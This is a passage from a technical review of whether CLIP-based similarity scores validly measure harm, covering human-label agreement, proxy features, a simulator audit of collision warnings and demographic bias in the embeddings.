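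An instrument's settings matter too. For the same generator and sexual prompts, Kumar and colleagues report that Q16 alone flagged 60.2 percent of pictures, while Poppi and colleagues report that Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 24.1 percent. Adding NudeNet can only increase the number of flagged pictures, so the papers must differ in their pictures, thresholds or way of counting, and their percentages aren't comparable.

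### How well the instruments agree with people

Poppi and colleagues also had three annotators judge each of 1,000 generated pictures, and the majority agreed with the automatic label from NudeNet and Q16 for 81 percent of them. Half the pictures had the label "safe" and half "unsafe", so random labels would have agreed 50 percent of the time. The observed agreement is about 62 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It is clearly lower than the 96.3 percent that Q16 achieved on the photographs with human moral ratings, possibly because the sample of generated pictures didn't exclude borderline cases.

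In another experiment, 20 annotators compared ShieldCLIP's pictures with those of three rival methods, without knowing which method made each one. They chose the safer picture in each pair or declared a tie. With ties split equally, ShieldCLIP won 88 to 90 percent of comparisons against each rival, which supports the conclusion drawn from the instruments that it is the safest.

But people saw differences in safety far more often than the instruments did. The share of 10.2 percent for SafetyDPO, a rival that trains a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, includes half of the ties. At most 20.4 percent of the comparisons were therefore ties, so the annotators judged one picture safer in at least 79.6 percent of pairs. On prompts from the same dataset, NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 2.8 percent of SafetyDPO's pictures and 1.0 percent of ShieldCLIP's, so they would have found a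 difference in at most about 4 percent of pairs.

The annotators may have noticed mild differences, such as a threatening posture, that fall below the instruments' thresholds. They may also have called a picture safer because they liked it better. If the differences were real, two generators with harm rates near zero can still differ in ways that matter to people, and a developer who relies on the instruments will miss those differences.

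### Human labels and the size of the encoder

The best direct comparison of a similarity reward with human labels concerns a robot's posture. Rocamonde and colleagues measured how far their CLIP reward for kneeling was from a person's yes-or-no labels, using a measure called the EPIC distance. For a task of this kind it depends only on the correlation ρ between the reward and the labels:

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

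A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and no correlation gives about 0.71.

They tested four CLIP models of increasing size. The distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the encoder's size, and histograms showed the rewards for kneeling and non-kneeling images moving further apart. But the robot never learned to kneel with any of the three smaller encoders, while it succeeded in every trial with the largest. A reward can therefore agree increasingly well with human labels and still be useless for training until the agreement passes some level that is hard to predict.

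Rendering also mattered, as it did in the hill-climbing task. With the largest encoder, the robot knelt in 36 percent of trials under the simulator's original graphics, 91 percent with more realistic colours, and 100 percent when the camera position was also improved. In the matrix, rendering is part of the method, and it influenced the result as much as a trait would.

The comparison relied on a single rater and used only images from robots trained with the largest encoder, so it didn't test how well the smaller encoders score images from robots trained with them. SafeDiffusion-R1 uses an encoder with the same architecture as the third of the four models, the largest that failed. Its encoder may still recognise nudity, which is easier to see than a posture and for which it was trained differently. But a developer can't assume that good results with one encoder will carry over to a smaller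 one.

### Clear cases and fine distinctions

CLIP embeddings separate obviously safe pictures from obviously unsafe ones very well. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) collected 500 neutral and 500 pornographic pictures from a public dataset. They gave each of 2,000 new pictures the label of the most similar picture in the collection, measured by cosine similarity. An ordinary CLIP model classified 95.4 percent of the neutral pictures and 99.4 percent of the pornographic ones correctly. A specialised detector trained on 240,000 examples did only slightly better, with 98.2 and 99.6 percent.

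When Croce and colleagues added 500 suggestive pictures as an intermediate class, CLIP correctly classified 89.4 percent of the neutral pictures and 91.6 percent of the pornographic ones. Most of the new errors were harmless, since CLIP mistook only 0.2 percent of the pornographic pictures for neutral ones and put the other misclassified ones in the intermediate class.

These tests compare images with other images, so they avoid the gap between image and text embeddings and the problem of negated captions. A reward that compares images with captions could do worse with the same encoder. The pictures may also be separable by their general appearance. DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, correctly classified 79.0 percent of the neutral pictures and 86.8 percent of the pornographic ones in the three-class test. CLIP's lead over DINO is a better indication of what CLIP learned from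 language than CLIP's accuracy alone, although the two models also differ in design and training images.

A test of robot tasks suggests that similarity is less dependable for small differences. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, took four images from each of six successful attempts at tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. The images showed the task at 0, 33, 66 and 100 percent completion. A good progress score should rise at each of the 18 steps between them. Their score is

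$$\Phi=0.7\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}-0.3\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_0$$

where **x** is the embedding of the current image, **g** that of a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and **x**₀ that of the first image. The score rose from start to finish in all six attempts, but at only 13 of the 18 steps, and it rose at every step in only two attempts.

Even the perfect result needs some caution. The first image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the second term of the formula is at its worst at the start and improves with any visible change, even if the robot knocks over the cabinet. This favors a rise at the first step of each attempt, and first steps make up a third of the 18 steps. If a score were equally likely to rise or fall at each step, it would still get 13 or more right about 5 percent of the time.

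Zhang and colleagues also tried a method in which a vision-language model describes each image and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. At best, it got 12 steps right, one fewer than the CLIP score. Both methods had trouble with small objects. The CLIP score changed clearly when a drawer opened but was noisy when a peg went into a hole, and the vision-language model sometimes described a peg on the table as partly inserted.

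The difference between clear cases and fine distinctions matters for SafeDiffusion-R1 because its training compares 16 pictures made for the same prompt. Early in training, some pictures in a group may be explicit while others show fully clothed people, and the evidence from CLIP suggests that the reward can separate these. Later, when most of the explicit pictures have disappeared, the reward ranks pictures that differ much less, and training still follows this ranking even if it no longer reflects harm.

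### Similarity scores and graded ratings of harm

None of these studies reports the most useful figure, which would be the correlation between a score based on typed captions and graded human ratings of harm for the same pictures. Q16 comes closest, but its prompts are tuned to human ratings and its test leaves out the neutral pictures. The labels for the kneeling robot concern posture, and the annotators who checked ShieldCLIP's data judged the labels from NudeNet and Q16. The comparison could be made on UnsafeBench, a collection of real and AI-generated images for testing safety classifiers. For driving, a simulator's record of contact between vehicles can replace human ratings.

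For an image generator, a study could use the groups of pictures that training already produces. Human raters would judge each picture for nudity and for violence without knowing its reward. The researcher would correlate the ratings with the rewards within each group, because a correlation over all the pictures could come mostly from differences between prompts, which training does not use. With 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts, the raters would judge 1,600 pictures, compared with the 1,000 that Poppi and colleagues used to check their labels.

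## Discriminant validity: does the score track harm or something near it

A safety score can agree with other measures of harm and still track something that only accompanies harm. Pornography shows bare skin, injuries often involve red liquid, and many collisions happen in heavy traffic. An encoder trained on web captions could learn any of these associations. A score has discriminant validity only if it distinguishes harm from the features that usually accompany it, and researchers can test this only with cases where one occurs without the other.

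### Harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones

The table gives some examples of such cases.

| Harm | Usual companion | Harmless, with the companion | Harmful, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Bare skin | A swimmer on a beach | A sexual act between clothed people |
| Injury | Red liquid | Spilled ketchup | A broken arm with no blood |
| Violence | A dark, gritty art style | A gloomy painting of an empty street | A cheerful cartoon of a beating |
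| Impending collision | Heavy traffic | An orderly traffic jam | A fast car approaching a barrier on an empty road |

Suppose a researcher collects pictures with every combination of injury and red liquid, and measures their average similarity to the caption "a badly injured person". These numbers are invented:

| | Red liquid | No red liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| No injury | 0.28 | 0.20 |

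An injury raises the score by an average of 0.03 (0.02 with red liquid, 0.04 without). Red liquid raises it by an average of 0.07 (0.06 with an injury, 0.08 without). The score therefore responds more to the liquid than to the injury, and ranks spilled ketchup above a broken arm. A researcher who compared only bloody injuries with clean, harmless pictures would see scores of 0.30 and 0.20 and conclude that the score works well.

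Most evidence on how often CLIP-based detectors make such mistakes is indirect. In the test by Croce and colleagues, CLIP recognised nearly all the pornographic pictures but also labelled 4.6 percent of the neutral ones pornographic. This error rate matters most when pornography is rare. Among 10,000 pictures of which 100 are pornographic, the method would flag about 99 pornographic pictures and 455 harmless ones. A developer couldn't tell from an accuracy figure alone whether those 455 were swimmers, sculptures or something else.

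Schramowski and colleagues' method left nudity in oil paintings, which hints that art style could affect safety scores. But that method doesn't score finished images with CLIP, so the result may not carry over to similarity rewards.

Driving simulators allow a much more precise test because they record every collision and the distance to every obstacle. Tetteh and Fleming published three papers in 2026 on frozen CLIP as a collision warning. In the first, they presented the score as a way to anticipate collisions, but in the other two they found that it does something else.

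### The claim of an early warning

The main test is FormulaOne, a racing task in which a simulated car follows a walled track with barriers. The simulator records a cost of 1 for each time step the car touches an obstacle, and the total should not exceed 25 in a 1,000-step episode. It records no cost before contact, so the training algorithm receives no direct signal that the car is approaching a barrier.

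*Seeing Before Colliding*, the June paper, proposed CLIP as the missing signal. It deliberately words its danger captions to anticipate a crash, using "about to crash" instead of "has crashed", and says this wording makes the danger score rise several steps before contact. One recorded drive showed such a rise.

Tetteh and Fleming presented κ, a confidence value they calculate from the prompt margin, as a genuine predictor of danger. The main statistical evidence was its AUC on the two racing levels with barriers, 0.82 and 0.78. An AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for an uninformative score.

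The June paper also trained driving agents in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator with three difficulty settings. It counted an episode as a catastrophe if the cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. With the CLIP signals, the catastrophe rate fell from 41 to 26 percent on the medium setting but barely changed on the hard one. The paper explained that merging traffic on the medium setting gives several steps of visible warning, while roundabouts and intersections on the hard setting hide other vehicles until it is too late.

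### Contact under way and contact to come

In September, Tetteh and Fleming reported the same two AUC values but interpreted them differently. The positive cases were frames in which the car was already touching an obstacle, so the values show that the score is associated with current contact, not that it predicts contact.

These results are weak evidence even about current contact. On the first of the two levels, only 83 of 25,000 frames showed contact, and the researchers had fitted the settings of κ to the same frames they used to test it. Before this fitting, the AUCs were 0.13 and 0.34. An AUC of 0.13 means κ was usually lower during contact than at other times, although the June paper had described both values as near chance.

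The reversal comes from the absolute value in the formula for κ, which in its general form is

$$\kappa=|2\sigma(s(m-c))-1|$$

Here m is the prompt margin, and the settings s and c control the steepness and the centre of the curve. The original settings were 100 and 0, and the fitted ones on this level were 143 and 0.0223. Applying both to the median margins gives these values:

| Frame | Median margin | κ, original settings | κ, fitted settings |
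|---|---|---|---|
| In contact | 0.0115 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Not in contact | 0.0225 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The fitted centre lies almost exactly at the typical margin, so κ measures how far a frame's margin is from typical, in either direction. Contact frames get high values because their margins are unusually low, but an unusually safe-looking frame would get a high value too. Since κ scales the agent's reward bonus, the fitted version would also give the agent a much larger bonus during a typical contact than during ordinary driving.

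To test whether the scores give advance warning of contact, Tetteh and Fleming excluded frames with contact and checked whether each score was higher when contact would follow within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They used 180 episodes from each of two groups of trained agents. They tested κ, the margin, the similarity to the safe captions and the similarity to the danger captions, each in raw form and after adjustment for differences between episodes. The resulting 96 AUC values all lay between 0.149 and 0.497. Using the number of steps since the start of the episode as the score gave AUC values between 0.512 and 0.614.

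For the danger captions, AUCs below 0.5 are a clear failure, because similarity to "about to crash" was lower before a crash than at other times. They are harder to interpret for the margin and the safe captions, which would fall before a crash if they gave a useful warning. Reversing the margin's raw values gives AUCs between 0.68 and 0.83, but the raw comparison mixes episodes, so a low margin may only identify an agent that crashes often. After adjustment, the reversed margin's AUCs are between 0.51 and 0.64.

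Tetteh and Fleming had required κ to reach at least 0.60 after adjustment, 20 or 40 steps ahead, to count as a warning. Even reversed, it got no higher than 0.581. The danger score also correlated almost equally with contact 10 steps earlier and contact 20 steps later, so it gave hardly any information about when a collision would happen. The September results rule out a strong warning on this track, but they don't rule out a small drop in the margin before contact.

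### Returns without progress

The June paper also reported that its main method was the only one to combine a substantial return with an acceptable collision cost. The method's average logged return on the harder racing level was 31.8. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the trained agents without the CLIP bonus, the average return was 0.06, compared with the 10 an agent would have earned for reaching the first of the track's seven goals.

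The bonus made up nearly all of the logged return. The method converts cosine similarity from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.25 becomes 0.625. It multiplies the result by 0.1 and κ, then adds this bonus to the reward at every step. Without κ, images with a similarity of 0.25 to the safe captions would earn about 62 points over 1,000 steps, and images with a similarity of 0 would earn 50. In one version of the method without κ, the bonus made up 63.6 of the 63.9 points in the final log.

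No agent from the 20 training runs in the September driving test completed a single stage of the track in 1,000 total episodes. This makes the collision costs hard to interpret, because an agent that hardly moves rarely hits anything. Across six training methods, average cost correlated with distance driven at 0.98, although most of that correlation comes from two methods whose agents drove much farther than the rest.

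The choice of comparison could also reverse the result. The CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0 percent, which was lower than the 18.3 percent of a standard method with different training settings but higher than the 2.5 percent of the same standard method with matching settings.

### Conflicting results in traffic

The September paper repeated the MetaDrive experiments with newly trained agents and a stricter test procedure. The pattern changed completely.

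| MetaDrive setting | June, without and with CLIP | September, without and with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% and 35% | 14.0% and 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% and 26% | 26.0% and 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% and 31% | 31.6% and 19.4% |

The benefit had moved from the medium setting to the hard one, and the easy setting now showed considerable harm. The June explanation about merging traffic and hidden vehicles can't account for this, because it predicts a benefit on the medium setting and none on the hard one. The June explanation for the poor result on the easy setting was the limits of a front-facing camera, but the September paper describes CLIP's input images as views from above.

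The improvement on the hard setting has some statistical support. Its 95 percent interval runs from 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, and nine of ten matched pairs of training runs favoured CLIP. But when Tetteh and Fleming trained five more agents with the same CLIP configuration, the new agents had a catastrophe rate of 27.6 percent instead of 19.4. Some agents had also become passive. The CLIP-trained agents had no collision cost and very little return in 28.6 percent of episodes, compared with 5.2 percent for the standard agents.

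These tests did not use new roads either. MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing the requested number by the size of the scenario pool and keeping the remainder. The June paper enlarged the pool from 100 to 10,000 to keep test scenarios out of the training set, and then requested scenarios numbered 10,000 and up. Request 10,000 therefore returned scenario 0, so the tests still used scenarios from the training pool.

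The danger captions had almost no effect on the collision penalty, although the June paper had argued that they made it rise earlier in training. Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the penalty for 189 training runs with and without the danger-caption term, and the largest difference in any run was 0.00036. Any real benefit from CLIP must therefore have come through the reward bonus.

### An audit with agents that never receive the score

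In October, Tetteh and Fleming separated what the score measures from whether it improves training. They recorded drives by agents trained without CLIP and calculated the scores afterwards, so the scores couldn't influence when the agents crashed.

The audit looks at the start of each contact that followed at least 20 steps without contact. It expresses κ in standard deviations from its average for the episode, then compares the values 5, 10 and 15 steps before contact with values from a contact-free part of the same episode. The first analysis covered three agents, 180 episodes and 130 contacts. The calculations needed high numerical precision because the usual lower-precision format reduced the similarities to about 17 distinct values.

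κ fell about 20 steps before contact, which is 0.8 seconds in the simulator. It then stayed low without falling further as the contact approached. The drop was 0.160 on κ's scale from 0 to 1.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether κ falls simply because an obstacle is close. They matched each moment before contact with contact-free moments in which the nearest obstacle was at a similar distance and in a similar direction. Other versions of the matching used the distance and the time to contact for obstacles within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The drop remained between 0.131 and 0.153 in all five versions, and each version found matches for at least 98 percent of the moments.

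So κ contains some information about upcoming contact beyond the position of the nearest obstacle. The September test missed a drop of this size partly because it tested for a rise and used a high threshold for usefulness. The October audit investigated the cause of the drop.

### Near and distant obstacles

The encoder may be responding to the approaching obstacle, or to how closely the view resembles a racing car on a track, the scene all the captions share. When a car turns sideways or leaves its line, the view no longer matches that scene, and the car is also likely to hit something soon.

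The score fell more when the nearest obstacle was far away than when it was close, which is the opposite of what should happen if the obstacle caused the drop. The score fell by 0.34 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was in the closest third of distances, with a 95 percent interval that included zero, and by 1.37 when it was in the farthest third. The score also fell more when there was nothing within 45 degrees of straight ahead (1.80) than when there was something (0.79).

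Tetteh and Fleming didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. The interval for near obstacles runs from a fall of 1.07 to a rise of 0.33 and overlaps the interval for distant ones. The figure for an empty road ahead comes from only eight episodes. The comparison is evidence against the score responding mainly to nearby obstacles, but it doesn't establish that the score works better when obstacles are distant.

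Average κ shows a similar pattern. Over all driving, it was about 0.79 at intermediate distances, 0.72 in the closest tenth and 0.65 in the farthest tenth. A score that measured safety should not be lowest when obstacles are farthest away.

The individual captions also point towards the scene. Before contact, similarity fell most for captions that mention the car's position on the track:

| Caption | Group | Change before contact |
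|---|---|---|
| "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" | Danger | −0.53 |
| "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | Safe | −0.43 |
| "the car is driving in the wrong direction" | Danger | −0.34 |
| "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | Danger | −0.26, unclear |
| "the car is colliding with obstacles" | Danger | −0.08, unclear |

"Unclear" means the interval included zero. The score for the caption about being off the track fell the most, although the car was presumably more likely to be off its line at such moments. The score for "about to crash", the caption meant to predict a crash, did not rise.

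### The captions' shared direction

All eight captions describe a car being driven, and their embeddings are very similar. In the encoder used for most of the audit, the average cosine similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions, so the encoder barely separated the two groups.

The prompt margin does not depend on what the captions share, because their average embedding, **t̄**, counts equally on the safe and danger sides and cancels out. Tetteh and Fleming built a separate score from this shared part, **x** · **t̄**, which is the image's average similarity to all eight captions and does not distinguish safe from dangerous. Across nine agents, this score fell by 0.422 standard deviations before contact, 73 percent as much as the margin, which fell by 0.580.

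That figure compares two alternative scores, both of which fall before contact. **x** · **t̄** cancels out of the margin, so it isn't one of the margin's components, and the remaining 27 percent can't be the part that detects danger. A score with no concept of danger can produce most of the effect, so the effect is poor evidence that the margin measures danger, though this doesn't prove that the margin falls for the same reason.

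Regrouping the captions tests more directly whether the difference between safe and dangerous matters. If it does, the original division should produce a larger drop than nearly all of the other ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, the original produced the third-largest drop, behind two that mixed safe and danger captions. The chance of ranking that high at random is 3 in 70, or about 4 percent. The average drop was only 0.113, and some divisions produced a rise, so the meaning of the groups seems to contribute to the drop.

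This result changed as the researchers added data. They first tried three random regroupings, saw little effect and concluded that the distinction between safe and dangerous was responsible. When they tested all 70 groupings with three agents, the original division ranked eighth, which suggested that the distinction was not responsible. The original division ranked third only when they used nine agents.

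### Negated, absurd and off-topic captions

If the score depends on what the captions say about the car, changing what they say should change the score. Tetteh and Fleming wrote three replacement sets for the four safe captions and scored the same stored images with each set. The correlation in the table shows how closely each set's score followed the original safe captions' score within an episode.

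| Captions | Example | Change before contact | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | 1.00 |
| Negated | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 | 0.95 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36, unclear | 0.74 |
| Off-topic | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | −0.26 |

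The negated captions mean the opposite of the originals but get almost the same score, so a developer couldn't use this encoder to tell a safe car from one that is "not driving safely". But the negated captions contain most of the original words, and CLIP tends to ignore "not". An encoder that responds to "centered" and "safely" could give the same result, so this test can't show whether the encoder responds to the scene or to those words.

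The absurd captions avoid this problem because they mention the car but not its driving. Similarity to a racing car made of cheese also seemed to fall before contact, by about two thirds as much as the original score, though the interval only just included zero (from a fall of 0.73 to a rise of 0.004). Similarity to the off-topic captions rose, as we would expect if the view was becoming less like a car on a track and relatively more like everything else.

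Simple image statistics also changed before contact. In a comparison with three agents, edge count fell 61 percent as much as the margin did, and variation in brightness and colour fell 48 percent as much. The sample was too small to show that the margin outperforms either one. The margin clearly outperformed four general measures of how unusual an image's embedding is, so the captions add information beyond the fact that something has changed.

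### Larger models

The tests with rewritten and regrouped captions all used ViT-B/32, a small CLIP encoder that divides an image into 49 patches. Tetteh and Fleming also scored the images with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder with 256 patches, and with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They asked Qwen2-VL whether each description matched the image and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Some tests replaced the eight captions with two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision".

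| Model and captions | Safe score | Danger score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight captions | −0.53 | −0.23, unclear | −0.85 |
| ViT-B/32, two labels | −0.18, unclear | +0.39 | −0.69 |
| ViT-L/14, eight captions | +0.14, unclear | +0.84 | −0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, eight captions | −0.59 | +0.29 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, two labels | −0.41 | +0.23, unclear | −0.35 |

ViT-L/14 is the most important exception to the audit's negative findings. Its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact, as a real warning should. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 200 different random choices of contact-free moments, the interval excluded zero every time, compared with 72 percent of repeats for Qwen2-VL with eight captions and 51 percent with two labels.

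The audit's explanation is that ViT-L/14 separates the captions better. Its safe and danger captions had an average similarity of 0.794, compared with 0.883 for the small encoder. When an encoder represents captions almost identically, their scores have to rise and fall together. Results from the small encoder support this explanation, since its danger score also rose when two more distinct labels replaced the eight captions.

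Better separation allows the danger score to rise, but doesn't show why it rises. The larger encoder might recognise an approaching barrier, or it might associate a tilted view of a wall with words such as "crash". The researchers didn't repeat the tests with distant obstacles or absurd captions on ViT-L/14, so we don't know which. A developer using a larger, modern encoder has no grounds yet for assuming either that it shares the small encoder's failure or that it detects hazards.

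### The camera

A simulator can show the same moment from several viewpoints, which changes the picture but not the danger. Tetteh and Fleming used four cameras to render each moment of the racing drives and of two other tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, in which an agent moves among hazard zones. The table shows the change in the score before contact or, in the last two tasks, before the agent entered a hazard zone. An asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero.

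| Task | Driver's eye | Following camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

The researchers wrongly predicted that the driver's-eye view would be best in all three tasks. They then suspected that the hazards in PointGoal1 were hard to see from the front because the hazards are flat discs on the floor. They made the discs 30 times taller without changing any movement in the simulation, but this didn't significantly change one camera's advantage over another.

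A score can reasonably lose accuracy when the camera's view hides the danger, but the camera's position did not reliably predict where the score would work. A developer therefore needs to test each combination of task and camera.

MetaDrive is the most informative case because CLIP appeared to make agents safer there. With the overhead view used in training, the audit found no change in the score at any of 51 time steps around 416 contacts. If the score gives no measurable warning of contact there, the lower catastrophe rate on the hard setting needs another explanation.

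### A constant in place of the score

Tetteh and Fleming tested that explanation by training four groups of agents on the hard MetaDrive setting. The first group received no CLIP bonus, and the second received the normal bonus scaled by κ. The third received the bonus with κ fixed at 0.850, its average in ordinary drives. The fourth received the bonus with κ values recorded in a different episode, which vary as smoothly as the real ones but are unrelated to the current image. Tetteh and Fleming then evaluated each trained agent in 200 episodes.

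| Value of κ in training | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 0.281 |
| Calculated from the current image | 10 | 0.192 |
| Fixed at 0.850 | 15 | 0.176 |
| Replayed from another episode | 15 | 0.210 |

The agents with a fixed κ had the lowest rate, 0.106 lower than the agents without a bonus. Random variation between training runs would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.036). However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.133, so the true size is uncertain. The fixed and calculated κ showed no detectable difference, and none of the comparisons with the replayed κ was conclusive. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the calculated κ.

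The control may not have removed all information about the image. In the September version of the method, the bonus is κ times the similarity to the safe captions, which still depends on the current image even if κ is fixed. That similarity probably varied little, though. In the racing task, the standard deviation of the rescaled danger similarity was only 1 percent of its average. If the similarity to the safe captions varied as little, the agent received nearly the same bonus at every step.

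A fixed bonus could change how an agent drives even if the CLIP model detected no danger. MetaDrive episodes last at most 1,000 steps and continue after a collision, so an agent that takes longer to finish a route may collect the bonus more times. That would encourage slower driving, which fits the passive episodes in the September tests. The audit doesn't test this, but a developer could by giving the agent the same bonus without a CLIP model.

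### How far the findings extend

The evidence is strongest for the eight captions used with the small encoder and a driver's-eye view of the racetrack. In that setup, several tests that could have supported hazard detection did not. The score did not fall most near obstacles, similarity to the collision captions did not rise, and a score with no contrast between safe and dangerous did nearly as well.

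Many of the estimates are imprecise. The effect with the driver's-eye camera shrank from 0.80 to 0.45 standard deviations when the researchers increased the number of agents from three to ten. Other estimates based on three agents, including the comparison of near and distant obstacles, may also be too large. The effect didn't appear in one of the three groups of training methods, but that group had only two agents.

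The camera tests use one family of simulators, apart from a single view from MetaDrive. Simulated images differ from the web photographs CLIP was trained on, so a score might do better on real road scenes. The training experiment with a fixed κ covers only one traffic setting and one training algorithm. The audit therefore does not settle whether similarity scores in general measure danger, but it does show that a lower collision rate is not enough to establish that a particular score does.

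### Similar controls for image generators

Most of these controls would work for a reward like SafeDiffusion-R1's. A developer could score a fixed set of pictures with the original anchors, then score them again after replacing "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" with an equally pleasant but irrelevant phrase, such as "a well-composed photo of a teapot". If pictures of nude and clothed people kept the same ranking, the safe anchors would not be contributing a concept of safety. Regrouping the anchors would show whether the division into safe and unsafe matters.

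The constant-score control needs a change because SafeDiffusion-R1 compares each picture's reward with the average for its group of 16. A constant reward would give every picture an advantage of zero and provide no training signal about safety. A developer could instead shuffle the 16 rewards within each group, which keeps their average and spread but breaks the link between a reward and its picture. If nudity fell nearly as much with shuffled rewards, the reduction would have to come from some other effect of training, such as a general loss of detail in the pictures.

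## Demographic groups: bias in the embeddings and unequal scores

Even a reward that reduces nudity for the right reason may not work equally well for everyone. Pictures of a man in swimming trunks and a woman in a swimsuit can be equally harmless and still get different scores. If the pictures of women regularly score as less safe, a filter will block harmless pictures of women more often than those of men, and a generator trained on the score may learn to show fewer women.

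### Equal harm and equal scores

Let S be a picture's score, H its true harm and G the group of the person it shows. The score has measurement invariance if

$$P(S\le s\mid H=h,\,G=g)=P(S\le s\mid H=h)$$

for every score s, level of harm h and group g. Among equally harmful pictures, the scores then have the same distribution whichever group appears in them.

Suppose that a score measures similarity to unsafe captions, so that higher values are worse. Harmless pictures of group A average 0.20 and harmless pictures of group B average 0.22. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A filter that blocks everything above 0.24 wrongly blocks 2.3 percent of group A's pictures and 15.9 percent of group B's. A difference of only 0.02 in average cosine similarity makes wrongful blocking almost seven times as common for group B.

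Harmful pictures may have the same gap in scores. If their scores average 0.26 for group A and 0.28 for group B, the filter misses 15.9 percent of harmful pictures of group A and 2.3 percent of those of group B, so group A has less protection as well as fewer false alarms.

Unequal averages do not by themselves violate invariance. Suppose 10 percent of a website's pictures of group A and 30 percent of its pictures of group B are nude. A score that gives 0.20 to every clothed picture and 0.30 to every nude one would average 0.21 for group A and 0.23 for group B. The gap is again 0.02, but it comes from what the website shows, because the score depends only on whether a picture is nude and not on the group. To test invariance, a researcher therefore has to know how harmful each picture is, which is easiest if all the pictures are plainly harmless.

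In training, the same gap can change who appears in a generator's pictures. Suppose SafeDiffusion-R1 compares 16 harmless pictures for one prompt, eight of group A and eight of group B. Group B's rewards are 0.02 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The average advantage is then about +0.45 for group A and −0.45 for group B, so training makes pictures of group B less likely. This can happen only if the prompt doesn't specify the group, as in "a photo of a doctor". If the prompt names the group and all 16 pictures follow it, the same reduction in reward applies to all of them and cancels out.

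### Associations in CLIP

Radford and colleagues warned in the original CLIP paper that CLIP's training pairs were unfiltered and had taught it many social biases. OpenAI's early probes found that CLIP linked younger people with crime and matched descriptions of physical features especially well with pictures of women, according to *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022). That study tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one open-source.

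Their main tool is the embedding association test. For an image **x** and two sets of texts, A and B, the test computes

$$s(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\mathbf{a}\in A}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\mathbf{b}\in B}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

and compares two sets of images, X and Y:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of s over all the images. The quantity s(**x**) has the same form as the prompt margin in the driving rewards, so the test measures how much two groups' margins differ. By convention, an effect size d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap of 0.02 between groups A and B in the filter example corresponds to a d of about 0.9.

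Wolfe and colleagues came close to directly testing invariance for a sexual-content score. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male chief executives from Google, and did the same for doctors and scientists. They excluded sexually suggestive pictures, so the true amount of sexual content was about the same for both sexes. They measured whether each picture was closer to descriptions of sex or of the profession. The women's pictures leaned significantly more towards sex than the men's in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists, with effect sizes of up to 1.20.

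These results suggest that a CLIP-based score could rate a harmless picture of a businesswoman as more sexual than one of a businessman. But the size of the problem is uncertain, because the results depend on comparing sexual descriptions with a profession. If CLIP matches women less well with the text for "CEO", the margin shifts towards the sexual descriptions even if pictures of women and men are equally similar to them. A safety reward compares unsafe captions with phrases such as "appropriate image", which might produce a smaller gap. The pictures also came from a web search, so the women and men may have differed in clothing, pose or background.

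Another experiment compared photographs of the same people in different clothes. It used standardised photographs of ten women, each showing several emotions, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. Descriptions of anger matched the photographs with shirts significantly better in seven models, and descriptions of sadness did so in five. All ten women were white, so the experiment can't compare racial groups or women with men, but it does show that exposed skin can weaken CLIP's response to a facial expression.

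Wolfe and colleagues also tested VQGAN-CLIP, an early example of optimisation against a CLIP score, which adjusts a picture until its CLIP similarity to the prompt is high. When prompts gave only a child's or teenager's sex and age, an automatic detector flagged up to 73 percent of the pictures of girls as sexualised or pornographic, but never more than 9 percent of the pictures of boys. Nothing in the prompts was sexual, so the content came from CLIP, the image model it guided, or both.

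### Crime labels and the size of the training data

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested whether more training data reduces such associations. It compared two open-source CLIP models, one trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and the other on its successor, which has 2 billion. Both models classified portraits of volunteers from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, using labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

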